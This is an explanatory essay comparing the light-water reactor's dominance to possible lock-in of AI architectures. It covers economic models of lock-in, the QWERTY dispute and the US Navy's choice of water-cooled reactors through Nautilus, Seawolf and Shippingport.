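# Light-water reactor lock-in as a precedent for the choice of AI architectures

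## Reactor designs, AI architectures and the argument that links them

A light-water reactor is a nuclear reactor that uses ordinary water both to carry heat out of the core and to slow the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. Most of the world's nuclear power stations use one. In 1990 the economist Robin Cowan argued that light water owed this position largely to the US Navy, which adopted it early for submarines and developed it heavily. It had a large head start when a civilian market appeared, and it was entrenched by the time other designs were ready. This account comes from the abstract of Cowan's paper, as quoted in *Nuclear power reactors* (2011), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution.

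Economists call the result lock-in, meaning that buyers keep choosing a technology because earlier buyers chose it, even if a rival would serve them better once developed. It may also be happening in artificial intelligence. Today's leading AI systems share much of their design, and companies are building chips, software and data centres to suit it. If a safer design is possible, each year of such building could make it harder to adopt, which would make the history of reactors a precedent worth studying.

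### How a fission reactor makes electricity

When a neutron strikes the nucleus of a uranium-235 atom, the nucleus can split, releasing heat and more neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. A power reactor keeps this chain reaction steady and uses the heat to make steam, which drives a turbine as in a coal plant. The fuel is usually uranium oxide, in pellets about a centimetre across inside long metal tubes. Control rods, which absorb neutrons, slide in or out of the core to adjust the reaction's rate or stop it.

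Reactors also differ in their moderator and coolant. The moderator slows the neutrons, because slow neutrons are much more likely to split uranium-235. It can be ordinary water, graphite, or heavy water, which contains deuterium in place of ordinary hydrogen. The coolant is the liquid or gas that carries heat out of the core.

The choice of moderator also affects the choice of fuel. Natural uranium is only 0.7% uranium-235. Ordinary water absorbs some of the neutrons it is meant to slow, so a light-water reactor needs enriched uranium, commonly with 3.5–5% uranium-235, according to *Nuclear Power Reactors*, a guide from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body. Graphite and heavy water absorb fewer neutrons, so reactors that use them can run on natural uranium. A country without access to enrichment therefore had a practical reason to consider alternatives to light water.

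A reactor core keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fragments of split atoms are radioactive and go on decaying. The World Nuclear Association puts this decay heat at about 6.5% of full power at the moment of shutdown, 1.5% after an hour, 0.4% after a day and 0.2% after a week. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Decay Heat* (1992), a chapter of a training handbook, gives higher figures: 7% at shutdown, 2% within an hour and 1% within a day. A station that sends out 1,000 megawatts of electricity produces roughly 3,000 megawatts of heat, so even on the lower figures it has to get rid of about 195 megawatts just after shutdown and 12 megawatts a day later. If it cannot, the fuel melts, as it did at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011 after a tsunami disabled the cooling. Much of the case for other reactor designs concerns what happens to decay heat when the pumps and the power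 supply fail.

### Five families of reactor

The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Terms in PRIS Reports* classifies power reactors by coolant and moderator. Five families matter to the history of light-water reactor lock-in.

Light-water reactors come in two kinds. In a pressurized-water reactor, the water reaches about 325°C but is kept from boiling by a pressure of some 150 atmospheres, and it heats a second circuit, where steam forms. In a boiling-water reactor, the pressure is about half that, the water boils in the core, and the steam goes straight to the turbine. Because the water is also the moderator, the chain reaction slows if the water turns to steam, which is a useful safety feature. Holding the pressure requires a thick steel vessel or tubes. Light-water cores can also be small, because neutrons travel only a fifth as far in water as in graphite (Touran, *Nuclear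 Reactor Development History*, 2020). The small size mattered a great deal in submarines.

Gas-graphite reactors use graphite as the moderator and, in the British versions, carbon dioxide as the coolant. The early Magnox type ran on natural uranium. Its successor, the Advanced Gas-cooled Reactor (AGR), needs slightly enriched fuel but heats its gas to 650°C and turns about 41% of its heat into electricity, against 33–37% for most light-water reactors. Gas stores heat poorly. Helium, which some other designs use, holds about one two-hundredth as much heat as the same volume of water at the same pressure. The World Nuclear Association gives a similar reason for gas-cooled reactors having more trouble with decay heat, and says this trouble has limited the size of individual units.

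Canada has developed the heavy-water reactor since the 1950s under the name CANDU, and India builds its own. Several hundred pressure tubes hold the fuel and run through a large tank of heavy water. Operators can open one tube at a time, so they can refuel without shutting down the reactor. The design gets more energy from each kilogram of mined uranium than other types do, but it leaves more used fuel. Heavy water is an expensive moderator, but the design saves money on enrichment.

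A reactor cooled by liquid sodium needs no high-pressure vessel, because at atmospheric pressure sodium melts at 98°C and boils at 883°C. But sodium burns in air and reacts with water to give off hydrogen. Most sodium-cooled reactors are fast reactors, which have no moderator and can turn the uranium-238 that other reactors mostly leave unused into plutonium fuel. They can draw more than 60 times as much energy from the original uranium as other reactors do, but they are expensive to build and can take a long time to complete. India's 500-megawatt prototype started its first chain reaction on April 6, 2026, about 22 years after the project began, according to the American Nuclear Society's *India's PFBR attains criticality at last* (2026).

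Most molten-salt reactor designs dissolve the fuel in the coolant, a hot liquid salt, but some use the salt only to cool solid fuel. Fluoride salts boil at around 1,400°C, so these reactors too can run at atmospheric pressure. Some versions have a plug of frozen salt at the bottom. If the reactor overheats, the plug melts and the fuel drains into a tank where the reaction stops, without an operator or outside power. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran an experimental molten-salt reactor in the 1960s. The IAEA's *What are Molten Salt Reactors?* lists much that is still missing, including design safety standards, a supply chain, and a good understanding of the accidents specific to these reactors. China has had an experimental unit that produces 2 megawatts of heat since October 2023 and aims to finish a demonstration reactor that produces 100 megawatts of heat by 2035, according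 to World Nuclear News' *Chinese molten salt reactor achieves conversion of thorium-uranium fuel*.

The number of power reactors operating in each family comes from the IAEA's *In Operation & Suspended Operation Reactors*.

| Family | Coolant | Moderator | Usual fuel | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-water | Ordinary water | Ordinary water | Enriched uranium | 353 |
| Heavy-water | Heavy water | Heavy water | Natural uranium | 46 |
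| Gas-graphite (carbon dioxide) | Carbon dioxide | Graphite | Natural or slightly enriched uranium | 8 |
| Sodium-cooled fast | Liquid sodium | None | Plutonium and uranium | 2 |
| Molten-salt | Liquid salt | Varies | Uranium, often dissolved in the salt | 0 |

Seven graphite-moderated, water-cooled reactors of Soviet design and one helium-cooled reactor in China bring the total to 417. Light water's share is thus about 85% of reactors and 90% of generating capacity. (The sodium count depends on who is counting. Kriventsev (2025), in slides for an IAEA meeting, also lists as operating a 650-megawatt Chinese unit and several small experimental ones.)

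Light water's share is not shrinking either. In December 2025, 57 of the 62 reactors listed in the IAEA's *Under Construction Reactors* were light-water. Yet in the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed poised to dominate, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Lock-in could explain this reversal, but so could light water being the better design, and the fleet numbers are consistent with both explanations. The rival designs also differ greatly in how much evidence they offer for comparison. Gas-graphite and heavy-water reactors have decades of commercial service and sodium-cooled reactors have a handful of plants, while the case for molten salt rests on experiments and designs.

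### Four meanings of "AI architecture"

Reactor engineers have settled terms for different designs, but AI researchers use "architecture" in different ways. Some mean the internal structure of a neural network, and others mean something much broader. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) uses the broader sense, in which a system's architecture or design determines what data it can take in, what it costs to run and what its outputs are like. It helps to separate four levels.

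In the narrowest sense, an AI architecture is the type of layer a model uses. A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. Most large language models use the transformer, a 2017 design characterized by its attention layers. For every token (a word or piece of a word), an attention layer scores how relevant each earlier token is and mixes in information from those tokens accordingly. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, from about half a million for 1,000 tokens to about 50 million for 10,000. State-space layers, one alternative, process the text in order and carry forward a summary of fixed size, which takes less computation on long texts but can lose details.

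The model type is what the whole network does. The usual language model writes one token at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A diffusion language model instead starts with a blank or scrambled passage and revises many positions at once over several rounds. It can do this with ordinary attention layers, so changing the model type doesn't have to mean changing the kind of layer.

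Both kinds of model normally get their weights from gradient descent on large amounts of data. The training program measures the error in the network's prediction and uses backpropagation to work out how a small change in each weight would alter that error. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Each weight *w* becomes *w* − *η* ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the error and *η* sets the step size. Repeating this over a vast body of text produces a language model. One alternative is evolutionary search, which tries random variations and keeps the ones that work.

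The broadest level is the overall approach, which is currently to scale learned systems. The machine learns nearly everything from data, and developers improve it by adding data, weights and computing power. Klinger and colleagues recall earlier approaches, such as the logic-based programs of the 1950s and the expert systems of the 1980s, into which programmers wrote the knowledge and rules of thumb of human specialists. Approaches can also be combined. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used both a learned network and a traditional tree search.

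A claim of lock-in can hold at one of these levels and fail at another. Suppose the large AI companies all replaced attention with some other layer next year but kept their data, their training method and most of their chips. That would refute the claim that the industry is stuck with attention, but not the claim that it is stuck with scaling. Anyone who says that nuclear power is locked in also has to specify the level, because 74% of operating reactors are pressurized-water, 85% are light-water of either kind, and all of them use solid fuel to make steam.

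The level also matters for safety. In 2022, Klinger and colleagues worried about weaknesses of deep learning as a whole (many-layered networks trained on large datasets), such as unreliable behaviour in situations unlike the training data. If they are right that these weaknesses come from deep learning itself, a new type of layer would probably not fix them.

### The argument in six premises

Klinger and colleagues briefly mention the reactor case at the start of their paper, where they ask whether AI research is narrowing too soon. They cite it as a case where early military demand fixed a design "less suitable for civilian applications", alongside the petrol car's success over steam and electric cars. They found that the variety of topics in AI papers had stagnated, but did not test whether this would later prove to be a mistake. It is unclear how often other writers have made the comparison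 in print.

Half a sentence leaves most of the reasoning unstated. In full, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A design can win through an early lead and not through merit.
2. Light water won in this way.
3. A better and safer rival lost.
4. Similar forces act on AI architectures.
5. A safer AI architecture exists, or researchers could develop one.
6. Changing course is much cheaper early than late.

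The conclusion is that governments and companies should keep rival AI designs alive now, while it is still cheap to do so.

The reactor history supports the argument's conclusion, but the conclusion does not strictly depend on it. If historians showed that light water won because it was the best reactor available, the argument would lose its most striking example, but AI could still be heading for lock-in. The case for funding rival AI designs does depend on whether any of them could be safer or otherwise better. If none could, the reactor history would give no reason to fund them, even if Cowan was right about every reactor.

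These sources also don't support the word "safer" in the third premise. Cowan's abstract says that light water "is considered inferior to other technologies", but not by whom or in what respect. A reactor could be inferior because its electricity is more expensive or because it wastes uranium, and still be at least as safe as its rivals. Using the case as a warning about AI safety requires separate evidence that the losing reactors would have been less dangerous.

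The fifth premise combines a strong claim, that a safer AI architecture exists today, with a much weaker one, that researchers could develop one. Someone could check the first by pointing to such an architecture. The second is nearly impossible to disprove, so on its own it is little help in deciding how much money to spend. Klinger and colleagues offer a way round this by giving reasons to keep several designs going before anyone knows which is best. A spare design is a fallback if the dominant one turns out to have a serious defect. Some fields, such as medicine or education, may need a design that works with less data or is easier to inspect. New designs also often come from combining old ones, which is harder once the old ones have been abandoned. These reasons support the conclusion in a vaguer form, since they favour variety in general and don't identify which rivals to fund.

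The sixth premise also contains a tension. Changing course is easiest when a technology is young, which is also when people know least about which course is better. In the early 1950s, for example, nobody had run a commercial power reactor of any kind.

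## How an early lead can fix a technology in place

The argument's first premise is that a design can win because of an early lead rather than merit. Economists have worked on this idea since the 1980s, mostly without reactors in mind. They usually start from the model in W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Page counts more than 13,000 citations of the paper in an introduction to it, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*. Arthur's earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), gives the mathematics in full.

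Many technologies have what economists call increasing returns, meaning that they become more attractive as more people adopt them. Engineers learn from each aircraft they build and make the next one better, and a technical standard becomes more useful as more people use it. In a textbook market, adoption has the opposite effect. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive as it spreads, because builders use up the best dam sites first, so buyers return to the alternatives.

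### Arthur's model

The model has two technologies, A and B, and two kinds of buyer. One kind leans towards A and the other towards B, because their needs or circumstances differ. Buyers arrive one at a time, and each kind is equally likely to come next. They arrive when their old machines wear out and they can't wait, so each buyer picks whichever technology offers more at that moment and keeps it.

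A technology's value to a buyer is a starting value plus a bonus, *s*, for every earlier purchase of it. Suppose a buyer leans towards B, so B's starting value, *b*, is larger than A's, *a*. After *m* purchases of A and *n* of B, A is worth *a* + *sm* to this buyer and B is worth *b* + *sn*. The buyer chooses A if *a* + *sm* is greater than *b* + *sn*, which happens when A's lead, *m* − *n*, is greater than (*b* − *a*)/*s*.

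Beyond that threshold, even B-leaning buyers choose A. Their purchases lengthen A's lead, so nobody chooses B again. B has a similar threshold. Until the lead reaches one of the two, it rises and falls at random, and Arthur shows that it is certain to reach one eventually. Someone who knew every buyer's preferences, but not the order in which they arrived, could calculate each technology's odds but not predict the winner. With diminishing returns, the same random arrivals would have no lasting effect, because a technology that got ahead would lose buyers until the other caught up.

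The deciding lead can be small. In an invented example, suppose that buyers who lean toward A initially value A at 10 and B at 8, buyers who lean toward B value A at 8 and B at 10, and each purchase of a technology adds 0.5 to its value for everyone. When one technology leads by (10 − 8)/0.5 = 4 purchases, buyers who lean toward the other are indifferent. If they still choose the one they lean toward, a lead of five is enough to make every later buyer choose the leader. If each buyer is equally likely to lean either way, one technology reaches that lead after 25 purchases on average, and each has an even chance of winning.

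Now suppose that a navy buys five units of A before the civilian market opens. The first B-leaning civilian can get 8 + 5 × 0.5 = 10.5 from A but only 10 from B, and so chooses A, as does everyone afterwards. If the navy bought only three units, A's chance of winning would be 80%.

This outcome is hard to call a mistake, because A and B are symmetric and one group of buyers will be disappointed whichever wins. Suppose instead that B has more room for improvement, so each purchase of B adds 1 to its value while each purchase of A still adds 0.5.

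| Past purchases of the technology | A-leaning buyer gets from A | A-leaning buyer gets from B | B-leaning buyer gets from A | B-leaning buyer gets from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 13 | 10.5 | 15 |
| 20 | 20 | 28 | 18 | 30 |

After 20 purchases each, B would serve both kinds of buyer better than A. If buyers arrived in random order and the navy bought nothing, B would win about nine times in ten. But after five military purchases of A, the next buyer compares an improved A with a B that no one has bought. A then scores 10.5 to B's 10 for a B-leaning buyer, and 12.5 to 8 for an A-leaning one. Both kinds of buyer choose A, so B, which improves more with each purchase, never starts to improve.

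The discount needed to correct this rises quickly. Right after the military purchases, a discount of slightly more than 0.5 would win B its first B-leaning customer and reopen the race. After 20 purchases of A, the discount would have to exceed 8. Arthur similarly concludes that once the market has tipped, a small government subsidy to the losing technology achieves nothing, while a large one can drive out the technology that was winning.

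How much of this applies to reactors depends on whether the model's assumptions hold, including that returns keep rising. If learning eventually stops for each technology, buyers' preferences can again decide what they choose, and the two technologies can share the market. Arthur gives power generation as a field where most technologies face diminishing returns and so coexist, though he seems to mean rivals such as dams and coal plants rather than rival reactor designs.

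Arthur writes that people more often adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time than because of pure chance. By the time conditions change, users and equipment have adapted to it. In the model, a run of buyers who lean toward A comes before those who lean toward B. This is close to Cowan's account of light water, in which a navy that needed a reactor for submarines came before the electricity companies.

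### Cowan's bandit

Buyers in Arthur's model know exactly what each technology offers today. Early buyers of power reactors could not have known that. *Backing the Wrong Horse* (1987), Cowan's doctoral thesis at Stanford, addresses this problem by building on the multi-armed bandit, a puzzle from probability theory. A gambler faces a slot machine with several arms that pay out at different, unknown rates. The gambler pulls one arm at a time and tries to win as much as possible, with later winnings counting for less. Each pull brings in both money and information about that arm. In Cowan's version, the arms are technologies, and using a technology improves it.

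Cowan also assumes that a central planner makes every choice, so any remaining mistake can't come from buyers failing to coordinate.

In a second invented example, this time without increasing returns, even a perfect planner can end up with the worse technology. Long experience has shown that technology A works 60% of the time. B works 70% of the time, but the planner has never seen it run and considers every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. Each period's results count for 90% as much as those of the period before. The best policy is to try B first, because it might turn out to be excellent. If that trial fails, however, the planner's estimate of B drops from 50% to 33%. The information from a second trial would then not make up for the expected loss from using B instead of A, so the best policy is to go back to A. Using A reveals nothing about B, so the planner never has a reason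 to reconsider. B fails its first trial 30% of the time, so the planner ends up with the worse technology at least that often.

If the planner is unsure about A as well, a run of bad results from A can make the planner return to B. Cowan shows that with increasing returns, the planner eventually knows that all later purchases will be of a single technology, whereas without them the planner can never know that a particular technology is out for good. Central control does better than a free market on average, but even complete control can't guarantee that the better technology wins. Cowan's simulations also suggest that stronger learning effects bring lock-in sooner and make it more likely to favour the inferior technology. A plausible reason is that strong learning gives the most weight to the first few choices, which are also the least informed.

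### When lock-in counts as a mistake

Some economists doubt that lock-in does much harm. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence, meaning that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as the merits of the options.

In first-degree path dependence, an early choice persists but does no damage, as when someone parts their hair on the left for life. In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known that when they made it. In third-degree path dependence, the choice turns out badly even though people knew of a feasible option that was better after counting all the costs of adopting it. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that only this last kind is a market failure. They consider it hindsight to call a choice inefficient because of facts that nobody had at the time.

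Liebowitz and Margolis also expect avoidable errors to be rare, because anyone who spots one can make money by fixing it. In the example with the fast-improving B, the next hundred buyers (half of each kind) would get 3,625 in total from A and 5,850 from B. A company that owned B and knew these figures could sell the first few units at a loss and recover the money many times over. Arthur leaves this out of his model by assuming that nobody owns or promotes either technology. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that an avoidable lock-in can last only if someone knows enough to see the error but nobody finds a way to profit from correcting it.

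An early lead does not always fix a technology in place, even when there are increasing returns to adoption. Video recorders had such returns, because owners had reason to prefer whichever format their friends and the rental shops used. Sony launched its Betamax format in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. The rival VHS format, which used a larger cassette that could record for longer, went on sale in the United States in the summer of 1977. By mid-1979 it was outselling Betamax there by more than two to one.

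Another of their objections bears more directly on reactors. Supporters of a losing technology can always say that it would have become the better one with the same investment. For example, electric cars might have had far better batteries by the 1990s if manufacturers had kept building them since 1900. Liebowitz and Margolis call this "hypothetical path dependence" and point out that nobody can prove or disprove it. Cowan's 1990 paper is open to the same objection, since it defines the superior technology as the one that would have brought the greatest net benefit if it had been the survivor, which nobody can observe for the technologies that lost. Physics and the record of rival designs elsewhere can narrow the range of plausible answers, but they will rarely yield a precise figure.

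The economic historian Paul David, who developed the idea of path dependence alongside Arthur, answered the critics in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* (2000). David objects that the third degree is almost empty by definition, because if everyone involved knew they would gain from switching, even after paying all the costs of organizing it, they would normally have switched already. The test also takes the cost of escape as given. Suppose a bad early choice costs 100 a year and escaping it would now cost more than it saves. Liebowitz and Margolis would call staying put efficient, but David would ask whether people could have avoided the whole expense by choosing differently at the start.

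David also argues that lock-in does not require anyone to have acted foolishly or at random. In the well-known cases, among which he includes light-water reactors, the pioneers made deliberate choices, mostly for profit, but did not foresee the larger system that others would build around those choices. Foresight is also a less reliable remedy than Liebowitz and Margolis suggest. Arthur found that rational expectations about what later buyers will choose can make lock-in worse, because people adopt the technology they expect to win.

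The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Both accept that people can get stuck with something worse than they might have had, and they disagree mainly about whether this matters when nobody could have known better. It matters for anyone using the reactor case as a precedent, because a country that ends up with costlier or more dangerous reactors bears the loss whether or not its engineers could have foreseen it. But Liebowitz and Margolis are right that the lesson changes. If nobody could have known the better choice in the 1950s, the most a wiser government could have done was to find out more before committing itself.

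### The QWERTY dispute

The best-known test case is the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes designed the layout in 1873 to make the typing bars of an early machine jam less often. In David's account, typing schools happened to teach touch-typing on QWERTY first. Offices then bought machines that they could hire typists to use, and new typists learned the layout that offices used. The layout stayed in use even after jamming was no longer a problem.

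Researchers disagree about how much worse QWERTY is than the alternatives. In 1983 Arthur called it "manifestly inefficient" and mentioned a report that the Dvorak layout of 1932 was 35% faster. Liebowitz and Margolis later showed that the experiments behind the most dramatic claims for Dvorak were dubious, and cited ergonomic studies that put its advantage at 2–6%. Donald Norman, a specialist in ergonomics, more recently estimated it at about 10%. These last figures come from Puffert's survey of the controversy, *Path Dependence*.

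Puffert finds that the claim that retraining typists would cost more than it saved appears to hold, but that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's explanation of how QWERTY won. They suggested that makers of other keyboards could have trained typists themselves, but gave no evidence that the makers did so. How a technology won and whether it is worse than its rivals are separate questions, and QWERTY is a better example of an outcome shaped by history than of a costly mistake. Similarly, good evidence that the Navy influenced the choice of reactor would not show that light water was inferior.

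Puffert's survey contains a stronger example of harm, the small coal wagons that British railways used until the middle of the twentieth century. According to the historian Peter Scott, replacing them with larger, modern ones would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56% and earned society a return of about 24% on the investment. But the wagons belonged to many collieries and other owners, regulation protected those owners, and the railways would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. The wagons disappeared only after the government nationalized the railways and the mines. Puffert thinks the case may even count as third-degree path dependence, depending on what it would have cost to change the rules sooner. The first premise therefore describes something that can happen and sometimes has.

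### What a real case has to show

Whether the premise applies to a technology depends on four conditions. The most basic is increasing returns, which means that the technology gets better or cheaper because people adopt it, and not just because time passes or because of general progress that would also help its rivals. Economists have measured this kind of learning in reactor construction, but its size matters too, because a small advantage that soon levels off would leave room for competitors.

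The early lead also has to be contingent, meaning that an equally plausible course of events would have put another design ahead. A deliberate choice can create such a lead if the reasons for it had little to do with merit in the market that the technology later dominated. Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor programme, chose water deliberately, but he chose it for submarines. If a design was ahead because it was also the best for power stations, the lead just reflects its quality.

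A rival must have been better, or must have been likely to become better with similar development. This is usually the hardest condition to establish, for the reasons Liebowitz and Margolis give, and it requires a stated measure, such as cost or safety. If no rival was better by that measure, the early lead may have decided which design won but did no harm.

Finally, switching has to be hard enough to keep buyers where they are after they learn that something better exists. Long-lived equipment makes switching harder, and so do parts that have to fit one another. Spain, for example, has kept a railway gauge different from that of France because converting the network would cost an estimated $5 billion. Accumulated skill can also discourage switching. In the model in *The Bayesian Foundations of Learning by Doing* (1994), a producer who changes technology loses part of the expertise built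 up on the old one. But the model also gives producers a reason to switch eventually, because there is a limit to what they can learn about any one technology, and output can keep growing in the long run only if they repeatedly move to better ones.

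## How a submarine reactor became the first American power station

Accounts of why the US Navy chose water differ on Hyman Rickover's role. Cowan writes that Rickover favoured light water from the start, while Touran writes that he at first preferred sodium. The choice of water looks more accidental if it came from one officer's fixed preference than if it followed a comparison with the alternatives.

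The best evidence comes from *Nuclear Navy* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1974). Hewlett and Duncan were staff historians at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that took over American reactor development from the Army in January 1947, and they had free access to the classified files of both the AEC and the Navy. Rickover had urged them to write about the programme, but neither he nor the naval reactor staff saw the manuscript until it was finished.

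### From liquid metal to water

Diesel engines need air, so a diesel submarine has to surface or raise a breathing tube to run them. A reactor needs no air, so a nuclear submarine could stay underwater at high speed for as long as its crew could bear it.

In 1946 the Navy's ideas for such a reactor centred on liquid metal, which conducts heat very well. That March Philip Abelson, a physicist at the Naval Research Laboratory, proposed fitting a reactor into a German-type hull within two years, with an alloy of sodium and potassium carrying the heat to the turbine. His report contained almost nothing about the reactor itself. The U.S. Naval Institute (1970) describes a similar early Navy report, which officials set aside because the Navy had no official interest in nuclear propulsion at the time. Even so, the Bureau of Ships, which designed the Navy's vessels, paid two companies to study the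 alloys, and General Electric began a paper study of a liquid-metal-cooled reactor for a destroyer.

Rickover, an electrical engineer, arrived at Oak Ridge that June to learn about reactors. By early 1947 he wanted General Electric to build one that used slow neutrons and a liquid-metal coolant, which promised greater efficiency. The reactor would go into a small surface ship first and then, perhaps by the end of 1950, into a submarine. Rear Admiral Earle Mills, who headed the Bureau of Ships, thought this far too ambitious. The Navy gave General Electric more than $2 million for two years of work on heat transfer. But the law gave the AEC control of all reactor research, and the AEC allowed only $30,000 that year for the reactor itself.

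In the summer of 1947 Rickover's group toured the AEC's laboratories, asking which type of reactor to build first. Walter Zinn, who directed Argonne National Laboratory and knew as much about reactors as anyone in the country, favoured a slow-neutron reactor cooled by water or helium. The physicist Edward Teller advised the Navy to keep its first reactor simple and accept that it would not be economical.

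By the autumn Rickover had turned to the pressurized-water reactor, which Alvin Weinberg, the leader of the Oak Ridge physicists, had suggested in 1946. After studying many designs, Rickover thought this one had real promise, and he saw that a group of engineers at Oak Ridge under Harold Etherington could work on it. The group was designing a gas-cooled power reactor that the chemist Farrington Daniels had proposed. Rickover predicted that technical difficulties would doom the Daniels reactor and asked the engineers why they should go on with a project that had no future. They quietly began to study pressurized water.

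So Touran has the order of events right. Rickover backed liquid metal in early 1947 and changed course within the year. Cowan's version fits only from 1948, when the AEC made the submarine reactor a formal project.

### Why water suited a submarine

According to Touran, Weinberg's group gave two reasons for using water, one of which was size. A chain reaction dies out if too many neutrons escape the core before they split an atom, so the core has to be large compared with the distance that neutrons travel inside it. In the simplest theory, the smallest workable radius for a spherical core is *R* = π*M*/√(*k* − 1), where *M* measures the distance the neutrons travel and *k* is the number of new neutrons that each neutron would lead to if none escaped. With the same *k*, a moderator in which neutrons travel a fifth as far allows a fifth of the radius, and so 1/125 of the volume. Real cores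 don't scale this neatly, but water's advantage over graphite was large, and a smaller core also needs less shielding.

The other reason was that naval engineers already knew water systems, which were simple and reliable. The high pressure was less of a worry because years of work on steam and chemical plants had given engineers well-developed codes for pressure vessels, according to Atomic Insights' *Pressurized Water*, a blog post about the Navy's choice.

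But a water-cooled reactor needed a metal casing for its uranium that would survive hot water and absorb few neutrons. Zirconium resisted corrosion but seemed to absorb too many neutrons, until Herbert Pomerance, a physicist at Oak Ridge, found that most of the absorption came from impurities, chiefly hafnium. The two metals are so similar chemically that they are hard to separate, and in 1947 zirconium was available only in laboratory quantities at very high prices. Rickover committed the project to it anyway, a decision Hewlett and Duncan describe as intuitive.

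In September 1948, General Electric offered to build a submarine reactor that used neutrons of intermediate speed. Uranium-235 was extremely scarce, and Rickover objected that the fuel for one or two such reactors might run as many as six slow-neutron ones. He was objecting to General Electric's design rather than to sodium as a coolant, since his own 1947 plan had combined liquid metal with slow neutrons.

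Cost played little part in any of this. Hewlett and Duncan list economy among the proper aims for a laboratory reactor, but say that what mattered in a ship was simplicity, easy access for repairs and reliability over long periods.

### A choice made before the studies were finished

In 1948 Mills and Rickover pressed the AEC to let industrial companies develop different reactors in parallel. They argued that paper studies had not shown whether water, liquid metal or gas was clearly the best coolant, and that only building and running reactors would settle it. Zinn wanted Argonne to study all three and pick the most promising before anyone built anything. The AEC's scientific advisers told the Commission that they did not understand "the military or practical urgency" of a submarine reactor.

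The Navy got part of what it wanted in December 1948, when Westinghouse signed a contract to build a submarine reactor to Argonne's basic design. No one had yet chosen the type of reactor, which the contractors needed to know. Etherington, who had moved to Argonne with the group from Oak Ridge, thought water looked best but planned to examine each type until September 1949 before choosing. George Weil, a physicist on the AEC's staff, also wanted scientists to look at a variety of reactors before the Commission put a lot of money into a submarine.

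Rickover feared that open-ended study would drift into years of research, so he asked Argonne which approach would be best if it had to choose at once. Argonne's reply, which Zinn signed on March 21, 1949, was that water was the most promising on existing knowledge. Hewlett and Duncan remark that Rickover could have expected no other answer. Argonne's experts would have preferred to say that it was too early to choose, but the form of the question had ruled that out.

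Hewlett and Duncan consider the decision irrevocable in practice. Only Westinghouse and General Electric could have done the work on Rickover's schedule, and General Electric was then unwilling to give a submarine priority. Gas cooling ceased to be a candidate the same year, according to the Naval Submarine League.

On September 23, 1949, President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded a nuclear device. Within two weeks the AEC's director of reactor development was asking how to speed up the submarine project, which he understood to be last on Zinn's list of priorities. Zinn agreed to put it first, but only because the Navy considered it vital if war came within five or ten years. He noted that nobody had given him a reasoned account of how the Navy would use the submarine. The water reactor would use its fuel inefficiently, and Zinn would not have ranked it first without the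 Commission's emphasis on military uses.

The same pressure helped give Rickover a second reactor. General Electric had spent years designing a sodium-cooled civilian plant that would produce both electricity and new fuel. By early 1949 its engineers knew that the plant would probably not produce more fuel than it used, and in March 1950 the AEC declined to authorize construction. In April the company moved the plant's engineers to a sodium-cooled submarine reactor. It was the second time in three years that engineers designing a civilian power reactor had switched to submarines. Some leaders of the electricity industry had seen the cancelled plant as the last good chance for an American power reactor in the 1950s.

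### Nautilus and Seawolf

Rickover had the first water reactor built at full size on land, in the Idaho desert, while a Connecticut shipyard built the submarine that would carry a matching reactor. Most experts, including Weinberg, would have started with a cheaper pilot model. The land reactor had to fit inside a section of submarine hull, and Rickover once made the Idaho team move a coffee maker out of the hull because the submarine would not have one there. The reactor started its chain reaction on March 31, 1953, and reached full power by the end of May, as Touran recounts. On January 17, 1955, the submarine *Nautilus* signalled that it was under way on nuclear power.

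For the submarine project, engineers developed leak-proof pumps and a complete line of valves for radioactive water, learned to weld thick stainless-steel pipe, and worked out how to purify the coolant and cool the core in an emergency. Anyone who later built a water reactor could draw on this work, so the Navy filled the role of early buyer in Arthur's model.

The sodium reactor went into the Navy's second nuclear submarine, *Seawolf*. Its superheaters, which raise the temperature of the steam, leaked because sodium was incompatible with their steel. Rickover was again building the land prototype and the submarine at the same time, so both had the fault. Repairs were difficult because sodium becomes highly radioactive in a reactor and reacts violently with water. The crew plugged leaking tubes and eventually bypassed the superheaters, which reduced *Seawolf*'s efficiency.

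According to the American Nuclear Society's *Seawolf Tries Sodium*, Rickover told Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that sodium was "too dangerous for a ship". In March 1957 he announced that the Navy would shut down the prototype. The Navy later replaced *Seawolf*'s reactor with a water-cooled one. It could do so because the designers, to keep the hull at its full width and strength, had made the reactor compartment far larger than the sodium plant required.

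The Navy did test water against sodium, but only after Rickover had put water first, and the test was uneven. Westinghouse had a lead of more than a year. General Electric's reactor used neutrons of a different speed as well as a different coolant, and its leaks came from a particular steel that engineers might have replaced. But a better steel would not have changed how sodium reacts with water or made the sodium less radioactive. Those are strong reasons to prefer water in a submarine, where the crew lives a few metres from the machinery and may be weeks from a dockyard. They are weaker on land, where operators can keep their distance and shut the plant down for repairs.

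### From aircraft carrier to power station

Mills had told the AEC's reactor experts in 1947 that a submarine reactor would solve 90% of the design problems facing other power reactors. The AEC later acted on much the same idea, but with a larger pressurized-water reactor that Westinghouse and Rickover's staff were also developing, for an aircraft carrier. The carrier project was in trouble, and President Eisenhower cut off its funds. The AEC then turned it into a civilian power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania.

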